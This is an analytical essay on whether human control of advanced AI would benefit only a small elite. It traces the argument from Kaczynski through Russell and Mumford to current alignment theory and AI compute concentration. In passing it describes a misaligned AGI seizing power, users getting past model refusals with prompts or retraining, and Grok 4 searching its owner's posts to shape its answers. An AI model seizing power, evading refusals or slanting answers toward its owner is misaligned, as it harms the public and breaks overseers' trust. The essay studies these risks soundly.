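# Human control of advanced technology, and whether it would serve only a narrow elite

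## The argument and its origins

Human control of a technology is the ability of one or more people to direct, correct and stop it. Much research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) aims to preserve that ability as machines grow more capable. An older worry is that even if powerful machines follow human instructions, those instructions might come from very few people, and everybody else would have to live with what those few decided. Versions of this worry go back at least to the 1920s.

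Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive work, from bookkeeping to scientific research. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all of that work. Alignment is the match between what an AI system tries to do and what some person or group wants. That person or group is the system's alignment target. Alignment and human control can each exist without the other. If a system keeps pursuing the wrong goal but its operators can switch it off, they have control of a misaligned machine. A system might also share its makers' goals and yet run so much of their affairs that they could no longer stop it if they changed their minds.

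The word "some" matters in both definitions. An AI system that carries out a dictator's wishes exactly is well aligned, and it is under human control because a human, the dictator, can direct and stop it. The controllers are the people whose instructions the most powerful AI systems follow. They form an elite when they are very few compared with the number of people whose lives they affect.

### Kaczynski's passage

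The best-known statement of the argument is a 35,000-word manifesto by Theodore Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley who had moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs, as Moen recounts in *The Unabomber's Ethics*. His targets were scientists and leaders of technology industries. In 1995 he sent the manifesto to two newspapers and threatened to kill more people unless they published it. The Washington Post printed it on 19 September, under the signature FC, with a note that the Attorney General and the Director of the FBI had recommended publication. Kaczynski later pleaded guilty and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, received four life sentences on 4 May 1998.

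Kaczynski's crimes are no evidence for or against his reasoning. Moen judges it on its merits and rejects it. He grants that Kaczynski raises some legitimate worries, but objects that the case as a whole rests on standards by which technology counts as bad almost automatically, and that Kaczynski does not argue for those standards. This is a strong objection to the manifesto. It has less force against the few paragraphs on intelligent machines, because a reader could accept most of them and still think that technology has done a great deal of good.

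In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski (1995) supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. This is a stronger supposition than superintelligence because it includes manual work. Vast, organised systems of machines would then do all the work. People might let the machines make all their own decisions, or they might keep control.

Kaczynski declines to forecast what machines that decide for themselves would do, except to say that humanity would be at their mercy. He expects people to drift into dependence on machines, rather than deliberately hand over major decisions or have the machines seize power. Because machine-made decisions bring better results, people would delegate more and more of them, until the decisions that keep society running were too complex for any human to make and switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

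Kaczynski writes that if humans keep control, the average man may still run a few machines of his own, such as a car or a personal computer, but a "tiny elite" will control the large systems. He thinks such an elite already controls them, but he expects two changes. Better techniques will give the elite a firmer hold over the masses, taking away their means of pushing back. The end of human work will make the masses superfluous, "a useless burden on the system", so the elite will no longer have a reason to put up with them.

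Kaczynski thinks what happens next depends on the character of the elite. A ruthless elite may exterminate everyone else. A humane one may use propaganda, or psychological and biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until the mass of humanity dies out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may act as "good shepherds" who satisfy everyone's physical needs, raise all children under psychologically hygienic conditions and find each person a wholesome hobby. Anyone who grows dissatisfied will undergo treatment. Kaczynski thinks such a life would be so purposeless that people would need biological or psychological engineering to bear it. They might be happy, but they would not be free, and he compares them to domestic animals.

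The claim about purposelessness rests on a theory from earlier in the manifesto. Kaczynski holds that human beings need the "power process", which means having goals that take effort, reaching at least some of them, and in most cases pursuing them with some autonomy. Moen's complaint does apply here, since a reader who doubts the theory has little reason to think that a life of hobbies would be unbearable. The claim about freedom can hold without the theory, because a person may find a hobby deeply satisfying and still have no say over whether the shepherds go on providing for him.

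Kaczynski also considers only a few kinds of elite. Others might leave people alone with a guaranteed share of what the machines produce, or tire of power and give it away. He concedes that his scenarios are not the only possible ones, but says he can think of no plausible ones that are more palatable. He also considers the chance that AI fails and human work stays necessary, but even then he expects a growing surplus of less able workers. In a mixed case, where machines do the work of practical importance, people might keep busy shining each other's shoes and waiting on each other's tables. He despises that outcome, but it matters to the argument because the controllers may or may not need the people who are kept busy this way.

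### From Kurzweil to Joy

The passage reached a technical readership through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who quoted it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a book that looks forward to humans merging with their machines and becoming nearly immortal. Bill Joy, a programmer and the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference in autumn 1998 and received a partial preprint of the book. The page that troubled him most was headed "The New Luddite Challenge". The book doesn't reveal who wrote the passage until the next page. Joy began handing the book to friends, letting them read the passage and watching their reaction when they found the author's name.

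Joy (2000) quoted the passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in *Wired*. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he also wrote that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and felt bound to confront it.

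Joy's essay made the passage famous but left its argument about the elite largely unexamined. He took Kaczynski to be describing unintended consequences, like those that followed when doctors overused antibiotics. That reading fits the drift into dependence on machines, but not an elite that exterminates or shepherds the rest, since such an elite would be getting what it intended. Joy then turned to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the South American marsupials that died out when placental mammals arrived from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would drive the price of matter, energy and space beyond human reach, though governments could tax the robots' output and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. In his account humans compete with machines, and no human elite appears. By the middle of the essay, Joy had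 moved on to the danger he warned about at greatest length, that too many individuals and small groups could get hold of self-replicating technology. His remedy was to give up certain lines of research.

In the foreword to *Technological Slavery*, a later collection of his writings, Kaczynski grouped Joy with authors who worried mainly about physical disaster and machines replacing people. He pointed to the French thinker Jacques Ellul and the American historian Lewis Mumford for discussion of the harm to human dignity.

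### Russell and Mumford

Kaczynski's two ideas, that a few people would control the machines and that everyone else would no longer matter to them, both have earlier sources. The philosopher Bertrand Russell supplied much of the first. After the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published an attractive forecast of how science would increase human happiness, Russell (1924) replied in *Icarus or The Future of Science* that long experience of statesmen and governments had made him sceptical. He feared that science would serve "the power of dominant groups".

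Russell argued that ancient empires had to leave their provinces to practically independent governors because the centre could not reach them in time. The telegraph made it possible to send orders everywhere at once, and the railway to send troops wherever people disobeyed. Cheap printing favoured a few newspapers with large circulations, which made opinion more uniform and leaders stronger. Real democratic control could therefore shrink while formal democracy grew. As long as the sources of economic power stayed in private hands, he thought, only the few who controlled them would have liberty. He also imagined a state that used injections to give the children of the powerful a disposition to command and the children of workers a disposition to obey. The biology is obsolete, but the idea reappears in Kaczynski's engineered contentment.

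Russell concluded that, in general, science lets the holders of power carry out their purposes more fully, which is a gain if the purposes are good and a loss if they are bad. The same principle could summarize the present worry about alignment, since even a perfectly aligned machine does not improve anyone's purposes.

Russell differs from Kaczynski in two respects. First, the rulers he imagined would still need the population as workers and above all as soldiers, and he noted the difficulty of breeding people who are submissive at home and ferocious abroad. Second, he thought concentrated power might become less tyrannical with time. Only force would create a world government, in his view, and it would be cruel at first, but its masters would become less tyrannical once they felt secure, and a more thorough democracy might follow. This was conjecture that Russell did not hold very firmly,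 since he ended the essay by wondering whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

C. S. Lewis argued in the 1940s that what people call man's power over nature is really a power some men hold over others. Two decades later, *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964) added the missing half of the argument, about human work. It divides the history of technology between two traditions. Democratic technics is small-scale production that the craftsman or farmer directs himself. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings assembled thousands of people into work armies, military armies and bureaucracies. Mumford regards these as machines made of human parts, and their dependence on people limited them. Farming took the labour of some nine-tenths of the population, the villages resisted, and even Rome found it wise to leave conquered peoples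 considerable local autonomy once they had paid their taxes. A single break in the chain of command could make the whole system collapse.

Mumford argues that automation has removed a weakness of the system, its dependence on "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient" human components with purposes of their own. People would accept the change, he argues, because of a "magnificent bribe". Modern technics offers everyone food, housing, medical care and entertainment in quantities that not even a privileged minority used to enjoy, on condition that they take what the system provides and ask for nothing else.

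Mumford supports the argument only in part, because he denies that the elite is in charge. He writes that managers and scientists are as much captives of the organisation as anyone else, and that no visible person gives the orders. If he is right, what looks like control by a few may be closer to Kaczynski's drift, in which the people at the top could not change course if they tried. If human control means the ability to direct, correct and stop a technology, a group without that ability does not have control, even if it heads the organisation.

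### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, soon answered Joy's essay with *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), which charged him with tunnel vision. They argued that forecasters like Joy look at a technology in isolation and assume that after the first step, all the later ones are trivial. Such forecasters leave out governments, courts, social movements, professional bodies and markets, all of which can slow a technology down or redirect it. Brown and Duguid thought that warnings themselves set these forces to work. In their view, Malthus, who predicted starvation, and H. G. Wells, who predicted that technology would crush society, each helped to prevent what he predicted by warning of it.

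Brown and Duguid's best evidence is the record of past forecasts about technology. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of their argument, they recall the physicist R. M. Langer, who in 1940 promised household atomic power and cars that ran on a reactor the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but about 100 existed when Brown and Duguid wrote. Genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European regulators, Indian farmers and consumers in many countries objected. Aventis CropScience had earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, but faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize turned up in other people's grain.

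In their 2000 reply, Brown and Duguid judged that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or learning ability of a five-year-old. Current language models have made that judgement out of date. But the historical point does not depend on it, and still counts against Kaczynski, who moves from "machines can do everything" to "the masses are superfluous" without saying what the masses would be doing in the meantime.

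The reply was designed to answer Joy's fears of runaway replication, and it is weaker against the argument about the elite. Consumers could stop modified crops because companies wanted their money. Farmers who uprooted the plants owned the fields, and regulators answered to voters. Each of these checks worked because powerful people needed something from ordinary people. Kaczynski supposes that this need disappears, and if it did, a boycott would be of little use. The social systems that redirect a technology also include the governments and firms through which an elite would rule, so their influence need not favour the majority. The reply is strongest as a point about timing, because people may use their votes and their ability to withhold work before the machines arrive, while both still count.

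### The argument in six premises

Stripped of Kaczynski's psychology and his contempt for liberals, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans can keep control of the machines.
2. Few people hold that control.
3. The controllers no longer need other people's work or cooperation.
4. The others cannot resist or correct the controllers.
5. What the others receive therefore depends on the controllers' will.
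6. Such dependence is a loss of freedom even when the controllers are generous.

The conclusion is that human control alone does not solve the problem. Whether that is true depends on what "the problem" means. If it means only an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against human wishes, then human control solves it by definition. The argument is interesting only if the problem is the wider one of how people in general can be secure and free in a world that contains such machines.

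Premise 1, that humans can keep control, is a concession for the sake of argument. The rest of the argument is about what human control would be worth if people had it, so someone who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable will find it irrelevant but has no reason to call it false.

The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 4. Premise 5 follows from them and needs no separate evidence. If control were spread across most of the population, there would be few or no dependent "others". If a small group held control but the rest could vote it out, sue it or withhold something it wanted, what the rest received would depend partly on their own power. A critic can therefore answer the argument by showing that either premise fails.

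Premise 3, that human work will no longer be needed, gives Kaczynski's passage its horror, but the conclusion does not strictly require it. Slave owners needed their slaves and still had them at their mercy, and Russell's injected workers are useful but helpless. The premise does make matters worse, because a ruthless elite that no longer needs labourers loses its selfish reason to keep them alive.

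If the controllers no longer need other people, this also supports the claim that those people cannot resist, because strikes, desertion and refusal to pay taxes are among the oldest means of resistance and work only when the ruler wants something from the people resisting. Evidence that controllers will continue to need people would therefore weaken the argument considerably but not refute it. It would also matter whom they need, since depending on a thousand engineers would give those engineers leverage over them but give shoe-shiners none.

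Premise 6 determines how strong the conclusion is. Without it, the argument supports only a claim about risk. If a few people hold control and nobody can correct them, whether most people live well, or live at all, depends on luck in who those few are. This shows that control alone is not a solution, but one could reply that control by the right people would be. Premise 6 rules out that reply, because even under benevolent controllers everyone else would have lost their freedom, which no amount of generosity can restore. However, the premise relies on a contested claim about what freedom is, and a reader who thinks of freedom as getting to do what one wants may well reject it.

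None of the premises compares rule by a few humans with rule by machines, so the argument is no reason to stop trying to keep machines under control. It also does not support Kaczynski's remedy, which was to "dump the whole stinking system". Premises 2 and 4 describe arrangements among people, which people might change while keeping the machines. Kaczynski ruled this out only because he had decided, in the second paragraph of his manifesto, that nobody could reform the system.

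## Whose control counts as human control

The claim that humans control a machine can mean that some human controls it or that humanity does. A machine that obeys a dictator is under human control only in the first sense. Ownership is ambiguous in the same way. If one employee holds all the shares in a firm, an employee owns the firm, but the employees as a group do not.

Arguments about AI safety often move from control by an operator to control by humanity. A typical one begins with the danger that machines will take power over humanity, then describes a method for making a machine do what its operator wants, and concludes that humanity will stay in charge. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar move in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He defined alignment as an AI system trying to do "what you want it to do", then spoke of "what we want it to do", and gave as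 his bad case a system working at cross purposes to humanity. Loose pronouns in conversation prove little, and Christiano's written definition is more careful, but they show how easily a speaker can shift from one person's wishes to humanity's without saying anything false.

Treating an operator's control as human control is sound for the purpose of preventing an AI takeover. An operator who wants to stay alive and in charge shares everyone else's interest in preventing one, so a machine that serves the operator on that point serves everybody. But the operator's wishes may conflict with other people's over how to divide land, income or political power, and where they do, a more obedient machine helps only the operator.

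### Operators, values, society and reasons

The literature contains at least four notions of a machine under proper human direction, and they differ over whose wishes count. The narrowest is in Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls a system aligned with an operator, H, if it is trying to do what H wants. A system that buys H apples, believing that H likes them, is still aligned even if H prefers oranges, because the definition concerns motive and not competence. Christiano deliberately left out the problem of working out what is right, which he thought less urgent and likely to need different techniques. His definition doesn't require H to be decent, and it doesn't take anyone else's wishes into account.

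In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) considers six things a system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. He finds a fault in each of the first five. A system may take instructions too literally, as when a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled endlessly and never finished the race. Intentions can be harmful, and the preferences that people reveal in their behaviour can be malicious or self-destructive. Informed preferences can also be harmful, because even a rational and well-informed person may want to hurt someone. And something may be in a person's interest, as theft sometimes is, without the person having any right to it.

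A system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". Because this definition lets an individual decide what is moral, an owner could build their own moral convictions into a machine and impose them on everyone else, and the machine would still count as aligned with values. Gabriel recognizes this problem and asks whether the moral beliefs that matter are those of one person, one society or the whole world. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse.

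Gabriel also doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem now and add whichever values people choose later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. He thinks this method may suit moral theories that maximise a total, such as utilitarianism, better than theories that give individuals rights nobody may override for the sake of the total. If so, whether engineers settle the method before the values are chosen matters a good deal to people who own no machines, since rights are the protection they would most want.

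*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) separates the two readings. It calls a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, even if this harms others, and socially aligned if it pursues goals that fit those of society and take into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In one example, Ted wants a program that screens job applicants without racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. The program still makes biased decisions, because it picks up names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. This is a failure of direct alignment, since the program does not do what Ted wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation, and carries on. His system is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

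The two failures call for different remedies. Better engineering could help Ted, but it would only help Mark do more of what he already does. Korinek and Balwit trace most failures of social alignment to conflicts between what an individual wants and what the group wants, and they look to norms, laws and other kinds of governance to settle those conflicts.

The fourth notion, meaningful human control, comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments worried that a soldier might be formally in charge of a weapon while only pressing a button when a light came on. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control. The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if they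 changed. The paper illustrates a failure of tracking with a program that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It was right about the pictures it had, but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The second is tracing, which requires that one can trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

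The tracing condition requires only one responsible human, so an autocrat could satisfy it alone. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to relevant human reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition does not specify which humans' reasons count. They also acknowledge that a system under meaningful human control may still pursue bad goals. Someone who thinks the reasons of villagers under a drone's flight path are relevant will deny that a drone responsive only to its commander meets the condition. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a later application of the theory, describes tracking in terms of a system's "designated controller(s)". This is easier to engineer, but it lets whoever designates the controllers decide whose reasons count.

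### The alignment target

*Misalignment or misuse?*, by the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), is the fullest treatment of how alignment affects people outside the controlling group. They use "AGI" for systems superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, which is closer to superintelligence, and they assume that such a system could overpower humanity. This produces an apparent dilemma. A misaligned AGI might take power for itself, since power is useful for almost any goal. But an aligned AGI would give the people it obeys more power than any human has ever held, and they might use it to subjugate everyone else. The second danger seems to arise only if the first is avoided, because nobody can carry out a long, complicated plan with a machine that pursues other goals.

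The argument for the second danger is that the definition of alignment covers only the alignment target, A, so it sets no limit on how badly the system may frustrate the aims of everyone outside A.

Suppose that a system's actions affect 1,000 people, one of whom owns it, and that gains and losses can be measured on a single scale. The system scores each plan by multiplying the effect on each person by a weight and adding up the results. If it is perfectly aligned with a wholly selfish owner, the owner has a weight of 1 and each of the other 999 people has a weight of 0. A plan that gains the owner 1 unit and leaves each of the others 100 units worse off then scores 1, which is better than the 0 for doing nothing. If everyone had a weight of 1, the same plan would score 1 − 99,900 = −99,899, and the system would reject it. The system is equally capable in both cases and pursues its target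 equally well.

The owner may care about other people, and a well-aligned system will then take their interests into account. Even a little concern can rule out the worst plans. If the owner gives each of the others a hundredth of the weight he gives himself, the plan above scores 1 − 999 = −998, and the system rejects it. But with the same weights, a plan in which the owner gains 100 units and each of the others loses 1 unit scores about 90 and goes ahead, although it destroys almost ten times as much as it creates. The owner can also lower the weights later.

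This system is aligned throughout by Christiano's definition. It may also be aligned with values in Gabriel's sense, if the owner sincerely believes that the others deserve nothing. It fails Korinek and Balwit's test of social alignment. Whether it is under meaningful human control depends on whether the reasons of the 999 count as relevant.

People have always had unequal access to technology, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that unequal access to AGI would be worse because the system is, by assumption, strong enough to dominate everybody. Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could disempower humanity should accept that an aligned one could do so for its owner.

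The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI, "by definition, tries to do what its operators want", whatever that may be, and that people would almost certainly exploit the resulting power catastrophically in time. His argument relies on this definition of alignment and on a low opinion of how people use unchecked power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the meaning of "alignment" cannot establish this by itself. A, the party an AI is aligned with, need not be an owner, a company, or even the whole human species. It could be the set of all moral patients, meaning every being with moral claims. Nobody with a moral claim would then be outside A, so the purely conceptual argument would fail. They conclude that whether alignment work makes misuse more likely is an empirical question.

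The reply is correct, but Friederich was discussing systems aligned with their operators, and his premise is true of those systems. Enlarging A to include every moral patient replaces Christiano's notion with something like Korinek and Balwit's, and many moral patients, such as infants and animals, could not be operators. The reply shows that a safe target is possible in principle, but it doesn't give any owner a reason to choose it.

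Aligning a system with a large group is also ambiguous. "Aligned with these 1,000 people" could mean that the system pursues goals they have somehow settled on together, or that it obeys each of them. If it obeys each of them, every member is in danger despite belonging to the group, because any other member could try to turn the system against the rest.

### Static and dynamic alignment

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system statically aligned with A if its goals agree with A's current goals, whether or not the agreement lasts. They call it dynamically aligned if the agreement lasts as A's goals change, perhaps because the system's underlying goal is to do whatever A wants at the time.

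An AI system's owner might set it to run a town's water supply for everyone's benefit, then decide six months later to cut off a district that has annoyed him. If the alignment was static, the system keeps supplying the district, but the owner now has a powerful machine that no longer does what he wants, which alignment researchers set out to avoid. If the alignment was dynamic, the system cuts off the district's water. On Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's account, static alignment carries more risk of an AI takeover, and dynamic alignment carries more risk of misuse.

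Human control requires something close to dynamic control. A machine that keeps its original goals against all later instructions might be benevolent, but nobody controls it. Safety researchers value corrigibility, the property of accepting outside correction, because people make mistakes when they specify goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a system that accepts any correction can also be used for any purpose.

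Alignment also comes in degrees. Partial alignment might prevent an AI takeover without making the system reliable enough to use for conquest. Or it might do little to prevent a takeover, yet make the system obedient enough for one catastrophic misuse.

### What present training methods do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then ask which outcome current methods make more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its predictions to adjust the first model. Constitutional AI replaces most of the human comparisons with judgements by a language model. In representation engineering, developers insert patterns into a network's internal activity, which can make it more or less honest, for instance.

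Companies usually aim to train models that are helpful, honest and harmless, and a harmless model refuses some of its users' requests. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged in 2025 that no company had managed to prevent misuse. Users kept finding prompts that got around the refusals, and a small amount of further training could remove those refusals. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to somebody with a dangerous aim.

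Misuse by designers matters more to the argument about an elite, because designers are few and don't need to trick the system. They can use the same techniques again to give it new goals, either by choice or because a government or company that controls them makes them do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the most straightforward scenario. They note that models such as GPT-4 refuse some requests even from their own designers, but think this protection is fragile when the designers can retrain the model. For the same reason, including many people in A at the start gives them little lasting protection. Someone may later overwrite that choice, putting the people in the original A at risk along with everyone else.

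Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their main argument is that a powerful system without alignment is too unpredictable to be of much use to anyone, while these techniques provide fine-grained control that works for good and bad purposes alike. The developers of constitutional AI similarly acknowledged that their method could make it easier to train pernicious systems. Nobody in this discussion has measured how much misuse the techniques add. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few techniques and call the question "necessarily speculative". They don't recommend giving up on alignment, which might still be worth having if it reduces the risk of takeover by more than it increases the risk of misuse.

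They are more convincing when they observe that leading AI companies tend to describe alignment as though its target were humans in general, which may mislead people about what the techniques do in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that harmful human use may begin with a system working exactly as intended.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

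Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, gave a small public example of an unclear target. Users noticed that when asked for its view on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and the visible record of its reasoning showed a search for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no standing instruction to do this and suspected the behaviour was unintended.

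A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation. According to the company, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said to align itself with the company. xAI said it had changed the instructions to prevent this.

If that account is right, the case shows that a model can default to its owner's views when nobody has specified whose views should count, but it is not evidence that Musk ordered the model to repeat his. Most users would not have guessed whose answer they were getting. They could complain, but only xAI could rewrite the instructions, and it could also have told the model to consult Musk's views every time if it had wanted that.

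### When the group disagrees

If only one person's control counts, the system needs to find out what that person wants, which can be hard. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) argues that a person's reasons, once weighed against each other, do not always favour a single course of action, so a system told to follow them may have no single right answer to find. If the control of 1,000 people counts, they may also want incompatible things.

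Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a way to think about this. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A person or a group may have control in this sense if it meets four conditions:

- It can set goals and change them.
- It has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
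- It has "requisite variety", a wide enough range of responses to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of its system have goals that fit together.

A group that cannot "come together" to choose goals fails the first condition. On this account, 1,000 people with a perfectly obedient machine are not in control if they have no way of agreeing on what to tell it.

Voting does not always produce an agreed goal, even when everyone votes sincerely. Suppose that the 1,000 people must choose between a hospital, a dam and a park:

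| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | Hospital | Dam | Park |
| 333 | Dam | Park | Hospital |
| 333 | Park | Hospital | Dam |

Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether a machine should build a hospital, a dam or a park, comparing two options at a time. The hospital beats the dam by 667 votes to 333, and the dam beats the park by the same margin, but the park beats the hospital by 666 to 334. Whatever the machine builds, about two-thirds of the people would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. It means that whoever decides the order of the votes may decide the result.

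Korinek and Balwit accept that complete social alignment is unattainable in practice and suggest working with a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. Everyone may agree that a poisoned river is worse than a clean one but disagree about dams. A machine could follow the agreed rankings, but another method is needed to decide the rest. If every decision must be unanimous, one person can block it. In a group of 1,000, majority rule lets 501 people direct the machine and give the other 499 no weight. If the group elects a committee, a few people again give the daily instructions.

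Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, which allows for a more modest kind of group control. The 1,000 people may never agree on what to build, but they may still agree on who gives the instructions, what those people may not do, and when to remove them. Stopping the people in charge also takes less agreement than directing them. People who rank the hospital, the dam and the park differently can still unite to stop a committee from building itself a palace.

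The same framework also supports an objection to the argument about the elite. Chin and colleagues think people can control the things they care about without controlling AI. A fishing village that reliably feeds itself controls that part of its life, even if it has no say over the most powerful machines. This is a fair reason not to equate having no control over AI with having no control at all. However, the village can rely on feeding itself only as long as the people who direct the machines are unable or unwilling to take its fish.

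The range of responses available to the public also matters. Suppose controllers can abuse their position in eight ways, each calling for a different response, but the public can only re-elect or dismiss them. At least six of the abuses then go without the right response. Chin and colleagues also count how often and how quickly a system can intervene as part of its capacity to cope. An annual vote gives people very little control over a committee whose machines can, within a week, make it impossible to remove. For humanity, and not just some human, to control such machines, people would need enough ways to intervene and be able to use them in time.

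## How few people control advanced AI

The second premise of the argument is that few people hold control of the machines. Testing it means counting the holders, and the count depends on what they hold. "Control" of an advanced AI system can mean at least four things:

- owning the hardware that the system runs on
- commanding the developer that trains the system and decides how it behaves
- having access to the system at its full strength
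- being able to veto its use, for instance by cutting off its computing power or ordering its operators to stop

These powers often belong to different people. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. If its contracts allowed it, Amazon could stop many of the machines Anthropic relies on, but it could not retrain Anthropic's models. A paying customer can give a model instructions but cannot retrain it or switch it off for anyone else. Only the people in charge of a developer come close to full control of its systems, and even its chief executive depends on the companies that own the hardware and answers to a government.

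### Chips and computing clusters

Concentration is easiest to measure in hardware. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Nvidia's share is different when measured by what the chips can do. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reported Epoch AI's estimate that by mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), but only 50% of peak computing power. The two figures differ because agents also need a lot of memory and fast connections between chips.

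Nvidia has less control than its large share of chip sales suggests, because a manufacturer gives up most of its power over a chip when it sells it. Nvidia can refuse to sell a customer more chips, but it also depends on its customers. According to Epoch AI, four or five of them bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.

Those customers are also the main owners of AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips. Stead and Hobbs say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone own over two-thirds, but in Epoch AI's more detailed estimates it takes five companies to reach that share. These estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' guesses, and they leave a significant minority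 of the chips without a named owner.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, reports that more than 60 very large data centres were in operation or under construction in July 2026, and that they account for roughly 27% of deployed AI computing power. China has only three of the top 60. China's share is larger in an Oxford University count cited in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, which includes hubs of all sizes and sorts them by the nationality of the company that runs them. In that count, American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Both counts leave very little for the rest of the world, and GZERO Media puts the joint share of the United States and China at 90% of global computing power.

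### The effective number of holders

The fact that five companies own 71% doesn't show how evenly they share it. To account for this, economists calculate an effective number of holders, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, and 1 divided by 0.30 is about 3.3. The market is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal holders. If one of the four held 97% and the others 1% each, the effective number would be about 1.06.

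When only a combined share is known, the formula still gives an upper limit. Five companies with 71% between them are least concentrated if each has 14.2% and everybody else has next to nothing. The squares then add up to about 0.101, so the effective number can't exceed 9.9. In early 2024 the limit was 12.6. The same method gives these results for the other layers:

| What the holders have | Known shares | Effective number |
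|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales by value, early 2026 | Nvidia 83% | at most 1.5 companies |
| AI hardware, end of 2025 | five companies, 71% together | at most 9.9 companies |
| Market for AI computing hubs, 2026 | nine companies, about 70% together | at most 18 companies |
| AI computing hubs by nationality, 2026 | US 87, China 39, Europe 6 | about 1.9 countries or regions |

The last row counts Europe as a single holder and excludes hubs run from anywhere else. The third row looks less concentrated than the second only because its limit is looser.

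### Inside the developers

Only a few companies train the strongest models, but they don't use most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025. Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta probably bring the total to less than half. The leading developers may use a much larger share within a few years, because their revenue and funding have let them increase their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown.

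None of these figures shows how many people are in control, because that number can vary while the company shares stay the same. Suppose one person runs each of the four companies with 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The effective number of people is then 3.3. If 100 people with equal say run each company, it is about 333. If one person runs the two largest companies and a different person runs each of the other two, it is about 1.9.

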